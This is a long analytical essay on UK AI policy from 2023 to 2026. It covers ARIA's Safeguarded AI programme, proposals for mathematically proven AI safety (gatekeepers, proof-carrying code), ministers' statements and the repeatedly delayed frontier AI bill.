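Dalrymple hoped to show by the end of the programme that, in at least one narrow field, an AI system with a gatekeeper could improve on both the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full use of the system in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds. Possible fields included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. ARIA noted that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so a 3 per cent saving would be worth about £210 million a year.

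Dalrymple's criteria for choosing a field show that this was far from a test for general-purpose models. He wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle and could measure well, and that stayed predictable despite small changes in starting conditions. Existing methods also had to provide a baseline for comparison. A power grid fits these criteria reasonably well, unlike a chatbot's conversations with millions of people.

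A successful demonstration on a power grid would therefore have supported a rule for AI in power networks more directly than a rule for the companies that develop frontier AI. Dalrymple saw the demonstration as a first step towards a general method, in which people would use frontier models to build specialised, verified systems for each important task. The demonstration would not show whether the method could extend to tasks in less predictable settings.

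### What ARIA hoped would follow

ARIA's ambitions went beyond research. On its early programme page, ARIA said it aimed to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". "Standards" can mean either levels of safety or official documents used to check compliance. ARIA said it wanted quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, which suggests it meant levels of safety. But regulators license both industries, so the comparison could also suggest that AI developers might one day have to satisfy a regulator.

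Dalrymple expressed a more explicit political hope in his thesis, under the heading "Aspirational theory of change". He wanted a worldwide scientific consensus that it was feasible to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, such as gatekeepers, without taking too long or sacrificing too much profit. Rival developers and countries would then have a reason to agree to this restriction.

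He supported the argument with a simple game. Two players each choose between ordinary AI development and development with guarantees. Winning the race with ordinary AI is worth 1 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. Choosing guarantees is safer but costly, because for T years the player earns only a fraction α₀ of the ordinary profits. If γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time, the share of the total value that remains is:

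α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)

Dalrymple uses an interest rate of 5.33 per cent, which makes γ about 0.95. He assumes that people currently expect a delay of 30 years and profits at 3 per cent of the ordinary level, which makes α about 23 per cent. He thinks that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6 per cent, which would raise α to about 54 per cent.

He also assumes that ordinary development has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A player who races against a restrained rival will almost certainly win, so racing is worth about 0.5. If both players accept guarantees that remove nearly all the risk, each receives about α. Racing is therefore the better choice if α is 23 per cent, but accepting guarantees is better if α is 54 per cent and the other player accepts them too.

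The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which Dalrymple supports with a mathematical argument from ignorance rather than evidence. If that chance were 10 per cent, racing against a restrained rival would be worth about 0.9. A player expecting 0.54 from restraint would then be tempted to break any agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it. Dalrymple argues about how to make restraint attractive and does not propose a British law to compel it.

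He comes closest to describing a compliance standard in a passage on intellectual property. He writes that the tools should be open because they might eventually support a global system in which developers check certificates from each other's AI "proving compliance with internationally agreed norms". A proof would then serve as a test of compliance, but with international norms that no government had yet agreed to.

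Dalrymple also wrote that AISI's technical work directly informed policy, whereas ARIA's research might open up new approaches to safety and governance in three to ten years (2027 to 2034, counting from 2024). ARIA planned to help AISI analyse "safety cases" for guaranteed-safe AI. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If AISI had come to regard proof as necessary evidence, the research could have influenced regulation. But a developer can also base a safety case on test results, and ARIA's offer to help did not commit AISI to preferring proof.

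### Did ministers adopt the aim?

A limited search for "Safeguarded AI" in Hansard, written parliamentary answers and government publications found no minister or DSIT document that endorsed ARIA's aim or named the programme. Most results dated from 2025 and 2026, so the search could have missed a passing reference in a 2024 debate. This makes it less likely that ministers publicly presented the programme as preparation for a legal requirement, but does not rule out private interest.

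Ministers had an opportunity to associate themselves with the launch. Under the framework agreement, ARIA tries to give DSIT advance notice of significant funding announcements so that ministers can take part. ARIA's launch announcement quoted Dalrymple and its chief executive, Ilan Gur, but no minister. Gur said that a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety". The ministers' absence is only slight evidence, because they may have been indifferent or may have been respecting the independence they had promised ARIA.

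The best reason to suspect a closer connection is that ARIA and the government shared a senior figure. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA and was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard the week after the summit in November 2023. The committee chair's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), about Clifford's later role at the AI company Anthropic, describes him as a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. He was well placed to explain ARIA's ideas in Downing Street, but this overlap does not show that ministers adopted them.

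The government continued to stress ARIA's independence in later years. In a June 2026 written answer about grants to foreign companies, DSIT said that Parliament had set up ARIA "to independently fund high-risk, high-reward research" (UK Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026). DSIT argued that ARIA's spending benefited Britain, but did not link that spending to any plan for regulation.

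## 2023 to 2024: Conservative ministers and the proposal to require proof

ARIA could fund research on formal guarantees without asking a minister, but only the government could propose a law requiring such guarantees. Between March 2023 and their election defeat in July 2024, Conservative ministers set out several times what they expected from companies developing advanced AI. Meanwhile, a few researchers argued for a much stricter rule that would ban anyone from deploying a powerful AI system without a mathematical proof that it was safe.

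### Principles first, legislation later

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. She did not intend to legislate at first, because she thought that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators would apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government expected to later place a legal duty on regulators, but not on developers, to have regard to these principles. It would drop this plan if the voluntary arrangement worked.

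The government said that regulators might need companies to "regularly test or carry out due diligence" on how a system functions, its resilience and its security. It also suggested technical standards as a benchmark. The government did not plan for regulators to ask for proof, but neither suggestion ruled it out, and a regulator could accept proof as a form of due diligence. The government also allowed sectors to adopt more specific principles of their own. An energy regulator could therefore have asked for a formal guarantee about a grid controller without any change in ministers' policy, if its existing powers allowed it. But the government declined to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, giving the example of a system that looks for superficial scratches on machinery.

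On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that only the companies building the most powerful AI models were testing them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He responded by setting up AISI. He would not rush to regulate, partly on principle and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He gave much the same answer when asked about regulation after the speech, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*.

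Sunak also wanted to work with other countries to "ensure AI systems are safe before they are released". This is the closest the speech comes to a pre-deployment requirement. But he connected it to the institute's testing, so the state would look for dangers and developers would not have to show there were none.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's reason for waiting. Quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" to say that nobody understands AI and its effects, given how much research had gone into explaining both.

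### What the government asked of frontier developers

The day after the speech, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for the few companies at the frontier. It describes in much more detail the evidence the government hoped to see. Companies would assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and set thresholds in advance for unacceptable risk. They would be prepared to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place. They would evaluate models throughout their lifecycle and let independent outsiders do the same. Before a large training run, they would also justify to the authorities their belief that the run did not pose an unacceptable risk.

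This request for a justification moves the burden towards the developer, as a proof requirement would. But the government suggested different evidence, including results from smaller models, descriptions of risk assessments and plans for later evaluations. It also wanted outsiders to verify that companies were following their own safety policies, which involves checking a company's conduct and not proving anything mathematically about a model.

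The government wanted thresholds to rest on "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. However, it doubted that any predefined set of observations could detect every identified risk reliably enough, because the science of evaluation was too young, and it advised companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well. A formal specification is meant to provide the same kind of precision as these thresholds, but if nobody could yet write an adequate list of tests, a complete mathematical specification was even further off.

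The guide was voluntary, and the government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published safety policies at its request.

Formal proof does not appear among the guide's nine processes or the practices under them. This omission is slightly more significant than the one in DSIT's later report on the assurance market, because the guide covered ideas that academics and campaigners were considering as well as what companies already did. The government thanked the Future of Life Institute for contributing. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, had published his case for compulsory proof seven weeks earlier, so officials had at least one contact who could have told them about it, though this does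 not show that anyone at the institute raised the idea. The government also accepted that its list might be missing valuable measures. It probably left proof out because it did not think a frontier company could do it in 2023, not because it had decided that no company should ever have to.

The government's objectives at Bletchley included agreeing what individual companies should do to increase safety and finding areas for joint research. A ministerial written statement published by UK Parliament gives evaluations of model capabilities and "new standards to support governance" as examples of that research. The statement does not describe the content of these standards, which could in principle have included formal ones. The government released notes of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), explicitly as the summit's chair and not as its own policy. A participant's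 support for a method in those discussions would therefore not commit a minister to it.

### The conditions for a binding rule

In February 2024, Donelan published the UK government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers now accepted that countries would eventually need binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, once they understood the risks better. They would consider such rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if they lacked confidence that companies would carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They also wanted to be sure that a new law would not unduly hold back innovation. These conditions did not specify what developers would have to show, so a law requiring either evaluations or proof could meet them.

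In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This promise was stronger than anything in the Bletchley guide. A company that took it literally would need to know that the risk was below the threshold, and a formal guarantee would be one way to establish that. But the companies chose their own thresholds and methods of assessment, and could rely on test results.

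Ministers were also paying for scientific advice. In his October speech, Sunak had proposed a "State of AI Science" report by an international panel, modelled on the one that assesses climate change. This became the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired. The interim edition, published in the same month as the Seoul summit, concluded that all the available technical methods for reducing risk had limitations and that none gave strong guarantees against harm from general-purpose AI. Bengio was sympathetic to formal guarantees, having also co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ministers could have read the interim report as a reason to fund research on guarantees, but it offered no method that was ready to be required by law.

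### The case for compulsory proof

Sunak thought the government should wait before restricting companies because too little was known about AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further, arguing for the same reason that companies should wait before deploying the most powerful systems. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in California. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, and it assumes that AGI may be hostile or controlled by a hostile person.

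Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal has three stages. Developers first use AI to discover the knowledge and procedures needed for a task. Other AI tools then rewrite the result as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula's 1998 thesis developed this idea for much simpler properties. Finally, the hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code that lacks a valid one. People keep control of the specification, and no AI writes the program that checks the proofs. This checker can be very small, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite one of about 300 lines for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

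They compare the legal rule to the approval of medicines. A drug company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, which gives it a reason to invest in clinical trials. Similarly, an AI company would have to meet safety standards that society had agreed on. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code that lacked a proof of compliance.

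Drug regulation is a good precedent for making the seller demonstrate safety, but not for requiring proof. Drug companies use statistics from trials on a limited number of patients, and regulators approve many drugs that harm a few patients. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. Requiring quantitative bounds would be much closer to how medicines are regulated. A government could do that, and put the whole burden of demonstrating safety on developers, without requiring any formal verification.

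Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the other prominent person associated with the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro credit him with a strong case for using proof-carrying code in AI safety. He also worked with Dalrymple and others on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which limits the burden on developers to systems above some threshold of risk or capability.

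Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious argument that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of possible states, and by a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, any statement about its behaviour that is true in every case has a proof. If no proof exists that the computer will follow a rule, it must be able to break that rule in some way, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find.

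This is sound as far as it goes, but a regulator would see only whether somebody had found a proof, and a safe system may have a proof that nobody can find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Written in a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates 40 symbols long. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will break long proofs into shorter pieces. Two separate proofs of 20 symbols leave only about 2.1 million candidates to search:

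2²⁰ + 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1 million, compared with 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

Someone still has to find the right place to divide the problem. Until the tools are good enough, a law requiring proof would block safe systems as well as unsafe ones.

If ministers had adopted the proof requirement in 2023 and applied it to language models, they would also have in effect banned them and stopped the existing industry. Tegmark and Omohundro think that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They want researchers to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark said in his talk that he and a colleague had done this on a small scale. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to turn it into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers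 correctly. Unlike conversation, addition has an exact definition that everyone accepts.

### Writing the rule for an electricity grid

To turn the proposal into law, someone would have to decide on the specification, the world model, the acceptable probability of failure and the program that checks the proof. These decisions would be easier for the grid controller than for most systems.

The controller's specification is fairly easy to write. The law could set a permitted frequency range and limit how many customers the controller may disconnect to stay within it. Engineers already measure frequency and disconnections, and a regulator could change the limits without redefining what a failure is.

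The model needs more continuous maintenance because each new cable or power station changes the grid, and a proof about last year's model may not hold for this year's grid. The law would have to specify who maintains the approved model, which changes invalidate an old proof, and whether the controller may keep running while engineers look for a new proof.

Choosing the probability is harder than it looks, because the proof covers only failures within the model. Suppose that Parliament limits the total risk of a frequency failure to one in a thousand per year. With δ, ε and n as in the earlier grid example, the regulator would need:

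δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.001

If the regulator splits the allowance equally between the two sources of risk, and the controller acts once a second, ε (the chance at each step that the model is wrong) can be at most about 1.6 in 100 billion. To confirm that by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to watch the grid for about 6,000 years without seeing the model go wrong. Testing the controller directly against the same half of the allowance would take just as long.

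A proof still needs evidence to support it, but that evidence has to be about the model of the grid. Engineers can support the model with physics, records of how components fail and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, without waiting 6,000 years. They can also reuse it for the next controller. A regulator would still have to judge whether all this was good enough, since a proof checker could not.

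The proof checker is the easiest part to specify in law. The regulator could approve one checking program and require the operator to show that the grid runs the same software that the proof covers. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that hardware enforce this. A British statute could bind operators and suppliers in Britain, but their full scheme depends on global hardware standards, including for chips outside British jurisdiction.

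### Writing the rule for a chatbot

For a general chatbot, the same checker would do. The other three items are much harder.

In her foreword to the 2023 white paper, Donelan observed that using a chatbot to summarise a long article presents very different risks from using it for medical advice. She took this as a reason to regulate uses rather than the technology. This variety of risks also makes a safety specification hard to write, because a developer who had to prove safety before deployment would need one that covered every use, including uses nobody had yet thought of.

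Andrew Dickson discusses misinformation in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), and points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. A rule against false statements would allow the photograph, while a rule against misleading content would need to define what misleads whom. Parliament could choose a definition, but people would disagree about it for political reasons, which mathematics cannot resolve.

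The world model would have to include the people who read the answers. A reader might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. As Dickson says, the developer cannot know beforehand which parts of the world, or whose minds, to model.

Nor is it obvious what the acceptable probability should refer to. Suppose that a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm. Over a year, the expected number of harms is:

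365 billion answers × 1 in a billion = 365

A bound that sounds strict for one answer thus permits about one serious harm a day. To keep the yearly chance of any such harm below one in a thousand, as for the grid, the developer would need a bound of about 2.7 in a million billion for each answer. Legislators would have to decide who may be exposed to how much risk, and so whether the limit should apply to an answer, a user or the whole country, before anyone could begin a proof.

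### Objections and replies

Dickson objects more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through certain flaws in its code, but they did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee that advocates promise, and that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, don't come with proofs that they will not crash.

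This damages the claim that proof can make harm impossible. It does less damage to the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the world model among their assumptions and allow a stated probability of failure. Dickson treats them as promising a failure rate of zero. A commenter on his essay similarly complains that he criticises the more extreme claims fairly reasonably but then assumes that the other proposals amount to the same thing.

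The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. A team at Google took several years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

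The commenter replies that advocates can ask for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If L is a list of prohibited sequences, the requirement could be:

For every sequence s that the machine agrees to make: s does not contain any sequence in L

Engineers could prove this about the machine's control software without simulating anybody. Dickson's objection still applies to a virus not on the list, the case that worries people most about advanced AI. The two sides have different statements in mind, and each is right about its own. A legislator would have to choose between a feasible proof and one that covers the whole danger.

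Advocates also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson replies that this help will come too late, after the dangerous systems exist. Tegmark and Omohundro partly concede this, saying that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can explain all its own knowledge as code, so they also propose using a second AI to examine the first. Supporters add that the slow uptake of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future, because attackers and mathematical tools will both be far more capable. Better tools would help people find proofs, but people would still have to decide what counts as misinformation and how many harms a year are acceptable.

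Some critics doubt that proof is possible for such systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that a proof about a real-world AGI might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing power. These are informed intuitions, not theorems, and the point about physics would apply equally to a safety proof for a bridge. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

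A government persuaded by both sides could still have required proof for a few components, such as the locks on a DNA synthesiser or the login system that protects a model from theft. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with components like these because engineers can state precisely what a secure login must prevent. Such a rule would apply mainly to equipment makers and computer security teams. It would not specify how a frontier developer should show that the model itself was safe to release.

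## July 2024 to summer 2026: the promised frontier AI bill

Labour fought the 2024 general election on a firmer promise than the Conservatives had made. Its manifesto, published on 13 June, promised "binding regulation" of AI, as LBC reported in *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). Computer Weekly quoted the full commitment, which applied to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By August 2026 the government still had not published the text of this proposed law, informally called the frontier AI bill.

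The promise became slightly weaker when Labour took office. In the King's Speech, the monarch reads out the government's plans for a session of Parliament. On 17 July 2024 King Charles said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. In the transcript, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), officials added the titles of planned bills in brackets, including one on football governance, but they gave no title for an AI bill. Journalists had widely predicted one, according to Euronews (2024). The law firm Osborne Clarke found only two mentions of AI in the accompanying briefing notes, as it explained in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?*

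### What ministers said the bill would do

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had described his plans while in opposition. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code that would make companies share their testing data, according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. AISI would scrutinise the data, the law firm Skadden explained in *New UK Government Announces AI and Cybersecurity Reforms* (2024), but Kyle also said that "we don't want to stop this development". In July the newsletter Transformer quoted his plan to "legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data".

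A company could meet a duty to release data even if its model were unsafe. If the model failed nine out of ten safety tests, the company could comply by sending AISI all ten results. AISI or the public might then put pressure on the company.

Kyle made his first detailed statement as a minister on 26 July 2024, in the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He said the bill would apply to a small number of developers and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". It would put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its job. Kyle did not specify what developers would have to do.

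In the same statement, Kyle announced that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, would write a plan for expanding the use of AI. ARIA had launched Safeguarded AI three months earlier, but Kyle asked Clifford for advice on growth, computing power and talent, and did not connect ARIA's research with the bill. He had an easy opportunity to do so, because the statement covered both frontier regulation and Clifford's plan, but the omission doesn't show that he had considered and rejected the connection.

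That summer Kyle told technology companies that he did not want a "Christmas tree bill", on which everyone hangs their own provisions, according to Computing. He wanted to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. On 6 November he repeated both aims at a Financial Times conference. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and called it "a good code", in remarks that Slashdot reposted in *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. In a Lords debate on 21 November, Lord Vallance, a minister in Kyle's department, also spoke of binding requirements on a handful of companies (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications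 and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

Kyle's first aim was ambiguous because companies had made more than one kind of voluntary commitment. Some had agreed to let AISI test their models. At the Seoul summit, companies had also promised to hold back models whose risks exceeded thresholds the companies had set themselves. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, told MPs on 15 January 2025 that the bill would "build on the voluntary commitments secured at the Seoul and Bletchley AI Summits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2025). She did not say which commitments would become law, or whether Parliament would change them first.

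The choice would have made a large difference to what developers had to show. Suppose that a company sets a limit T on the yearly probability that its model helps somebody build a biological weapon, and that R is the real probability. Under a law that guaranteed access for testing, the company would comply by giving AISI the model, even if AISI then found that R was far above T. Under a law that enforced the Seoul promise, the company would need evidence for this claim before it released the model:

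R ≤ T

A developer could offer test results, expert forecasts or a safety case as evidence of safety, or a formal guarantee if anyone knew how to produce one. The law would require a formal guarantee only if Parliament ruled out the other kinds of evidence, and no minister proposed that.

Kyle came closest to ruling out a proof requirement on 3 December 2024, when he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports his assurance that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing when the voluntary framework became law. No company had agreed to supply proofs under that framework, so requiring them would have made the conditions much stricter. Kyle's assurance is the best evidence that he did not intend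 this bill to demand formal guarantees, but it applied only to this bill, and he or a successor could have changed course.

Hersey also reports that Kyle wanted the legislation to be broad, to avoid "over-regulation". This fits Kyle's earlier description of the bill as "highly targeted" if he meant general duties on very few companies. But broad duties would have left someone else to decide what counted as compliance.

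Ministers did not describe AISI, the obvious candidate, as a licensing authority. In its January 2025 reply to an earlier report from the Commons committee, the government said that a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's role "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", as the law firm Wiggin reported in *Governance of AI*. AISI was also still negotiating access to models before and after their release. The government did not mention any role for AISI in approving specifications or checking proofs. It had not decided which models the law would cover and planned to consult on this, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

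Newspapers later described the bill as requiring companies to submit models to AISI for testing. Computing did not report that AISI would have been able to block a release, although its description of AISI "vetting" new models, in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, might suggest that AISI could fail them.

These descriptions mention access for testing, the release of safety data, and commitments companies had already made, but none mentions formal guarantees or safety cases.

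### What an unpublished bill can prove

Between July 2024 and January 2025, ministers told Parliament several times that they intended to bind frontier developers by law. On the scale of official commitments, this was a stated plan for a legal duty, but not a stated plan to require proof, because the duty they described concerned testing and disclosure.

Without the bill's text, nobody outside government can know whether officials considered going further. A draft might have let ministers specify acceptable evidence later, through regulations or a code of practice. They could then have used that power to require formal guarantees or a particular set of tests. Kyle's preference for broad legislation makes such a power plausible, but there is no evidence that he planned one.

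A complete draft may never have existed. The Tony Blair Institute wrote that the government was drafting a bill. On 25 June 2025, however, the minister Chris Bryant told MPs that the government would introduce proposals "as soon as we have" them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Proposals* (2025). Officials may have written a draft that ministers had not approved, or Bryant may have been avoiding the question.

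The same uncertainty makes it impossible to conclude that ministers rejected formal guarantees. Kyle could have ruled out stricter testing conditions without having heard of ARIA's proposals. Equally, if ministers privately hoped to require proof one day, developers would still not have had the notice they needed.

### A timetable that kept moving

King Charles opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026 by announcing 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. AI legislation was "conspicuously absent", as the privacy professionals' association IAPP put it in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

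Ministers and journalists had given several different dates since the previous King's Speech. The official dates come from ministers' statements and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). The evidence for the delays comes mainly from press reports, including City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, which cites three unnamed Labour sources. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, which summarises later press coverage, is less reliable. The last entry comes from a Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

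| Date | Who gave the timing, and where | What they said to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Peter Kyle, statement to Parliament | A consultation "shortly" | UK Parliament |
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle, at a conference | Legislation within a year | Slashdot |
| 13 January 2025 | Government, paper presented to Parliament | A consultation, with a delivery date of spring 2025 | UK government |
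| February 2025 | Unnamed Labour sources, in the press | A bill no earlier than summer 2025 | City AM |
| June 2025 | Press reports | A wider bill, probably after May 2026 | Board Stewardship |
| 25 June 2025 | Chris Bryant, in the Commons | Proposals when the government had them | Westminster Brief |
| 17 November 2025 | A minister, in the Lords | No date that the minister could confirm | Westminster Brief |

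Reports of Kyle's November 2024 promise give different deadlines. Tech Monitor reported that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026. In the report that Slashdot reposted, he promised to present it in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Kyle missed his target of legislating within a year, but if the promise covered the whole parliament, a later government could still keep it.

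There is no sign in the public record that the government ever launched the consultation. It would have been more informative than any of these dates, because the government could have asked companies and researchers what evidence developers should provide, and respondents could have proposed formal guarantees.

During the delay, Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, though this was not the change he had promised. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons committee that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

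These examples all involve people using AI to do harm, whereas ARIA's approach was better suited to preventing accidents. AISI could still study accidents under its new name. Changing the name did not require an Act of Parliament, unlike the statutory footing that Kyle had promised.

### Liz Kendall and her ministers

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. On 3 December, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for her three main priorities. She named growth first, then better public services, and finally children's safety online together with skills for workers (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). She did not mention frontier AI legislation among them, though she may still have supported a bill.

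Later that month Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, answered two written questions about AI rules. In his first answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Standards* (2025), he said that standards were starting to take shape for particular sectors, such as self-driving cars, and that the government supported technical AI standards developed through international processes. Under this approach, a transport regulator or an international committee could decide to ask for formal verification. But Narayan did not name any technique, and the question was about using AI, not developing frontier models.

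The next day, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2025), Narayan wrote that "AI is already regulated in the UK" through data protection, competition, equality and sector rules. He said the government would act where these laws were not enough to ensure safe use, but he did not repeat the manifesto promise there. Kyle had promised a specific new law, but by then ministers were describing a possible response to gaps in the law.

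Lord Holmes offered an alternative in a private member's bill, which a member of either house can introduce without the government's support. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) proposes an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and monitor risks across the system. The bill would also put principles such as safety and accountability into law and strengthen auditing duties. Holmes describes his approach as "principles-based (rather than prescriptive)", so a developer could offer a formal guarantee as evidence but would not have to. He was still arguing for legislation in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

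On 20 May 2026, a week after the King's Speech, an MP cited warnings that advanced AI could threaten human survival and asked how the government would move from voluntary commitments to "enforceable, internationally agreed standards". According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister had just referred to AISI, a larger assurance industry and "robust regulation at the point of use", and began the reply by pointing to existing regulations. If the government had planned to require a particular kind of safety evidence, the minister could have mentioned it here.

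This evidence doesn't cover everything ministers said. Narayan discussed AI regulation with the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026), and Kendall answered more than 100 questions from the Commons committee in July. A remark about formal guarantees would be easy to miss in a long hearing, although a firm plan would probably have appeared elsewhere too.

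Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026. That summer, Ritchie's commentary *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged a government under Andy Burnham to deliver the frontier AI bill promised in 2024. Ritchie argued that the case for regulating models had once relied heavily on capabilities AI might acquire in future, but no longer did. His argument supports a frontier AI law but doesn't settle what evidence the law should require.

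### Why the bill did not appear

The press attributed the first long delay to the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. City AM's sources said that ministers were reconsidering their plans for this reason and that they feared discouraging American investment. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee, was worried about the same thing, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as the reports appeared soon after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris.

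Britain and the United States also both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but they gave almost opposite reasons, which makes the refusals weaker evidence of alignment. Law Gazette reported that an unnamed British spokesperson complained that the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. American pressure cannot explain why the government left the bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024, four months before Trump won the election. Kyle was still promising legislation on 6 November, the day after Americans voted.

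Copyright complicated the AI bill in 2025. The Lords wanted to use a separate data bill that ministers were trying to pass to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Kyle faced this demand again in the Commons on 22 May (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). According to Board Stewardship, ministers then decided to include copyright in a larger AI bill and postpone it to the next session. That would have reversed Kyle's promise to keep the bill narrow. Board Stewardship is a weak source, since it refers to a "possible" Trump administration months after Trump took office. But Bryant's exchange in June offers some support, because the MP who had asked him about AI legislation immediately followed up with a question about copyright licensing.

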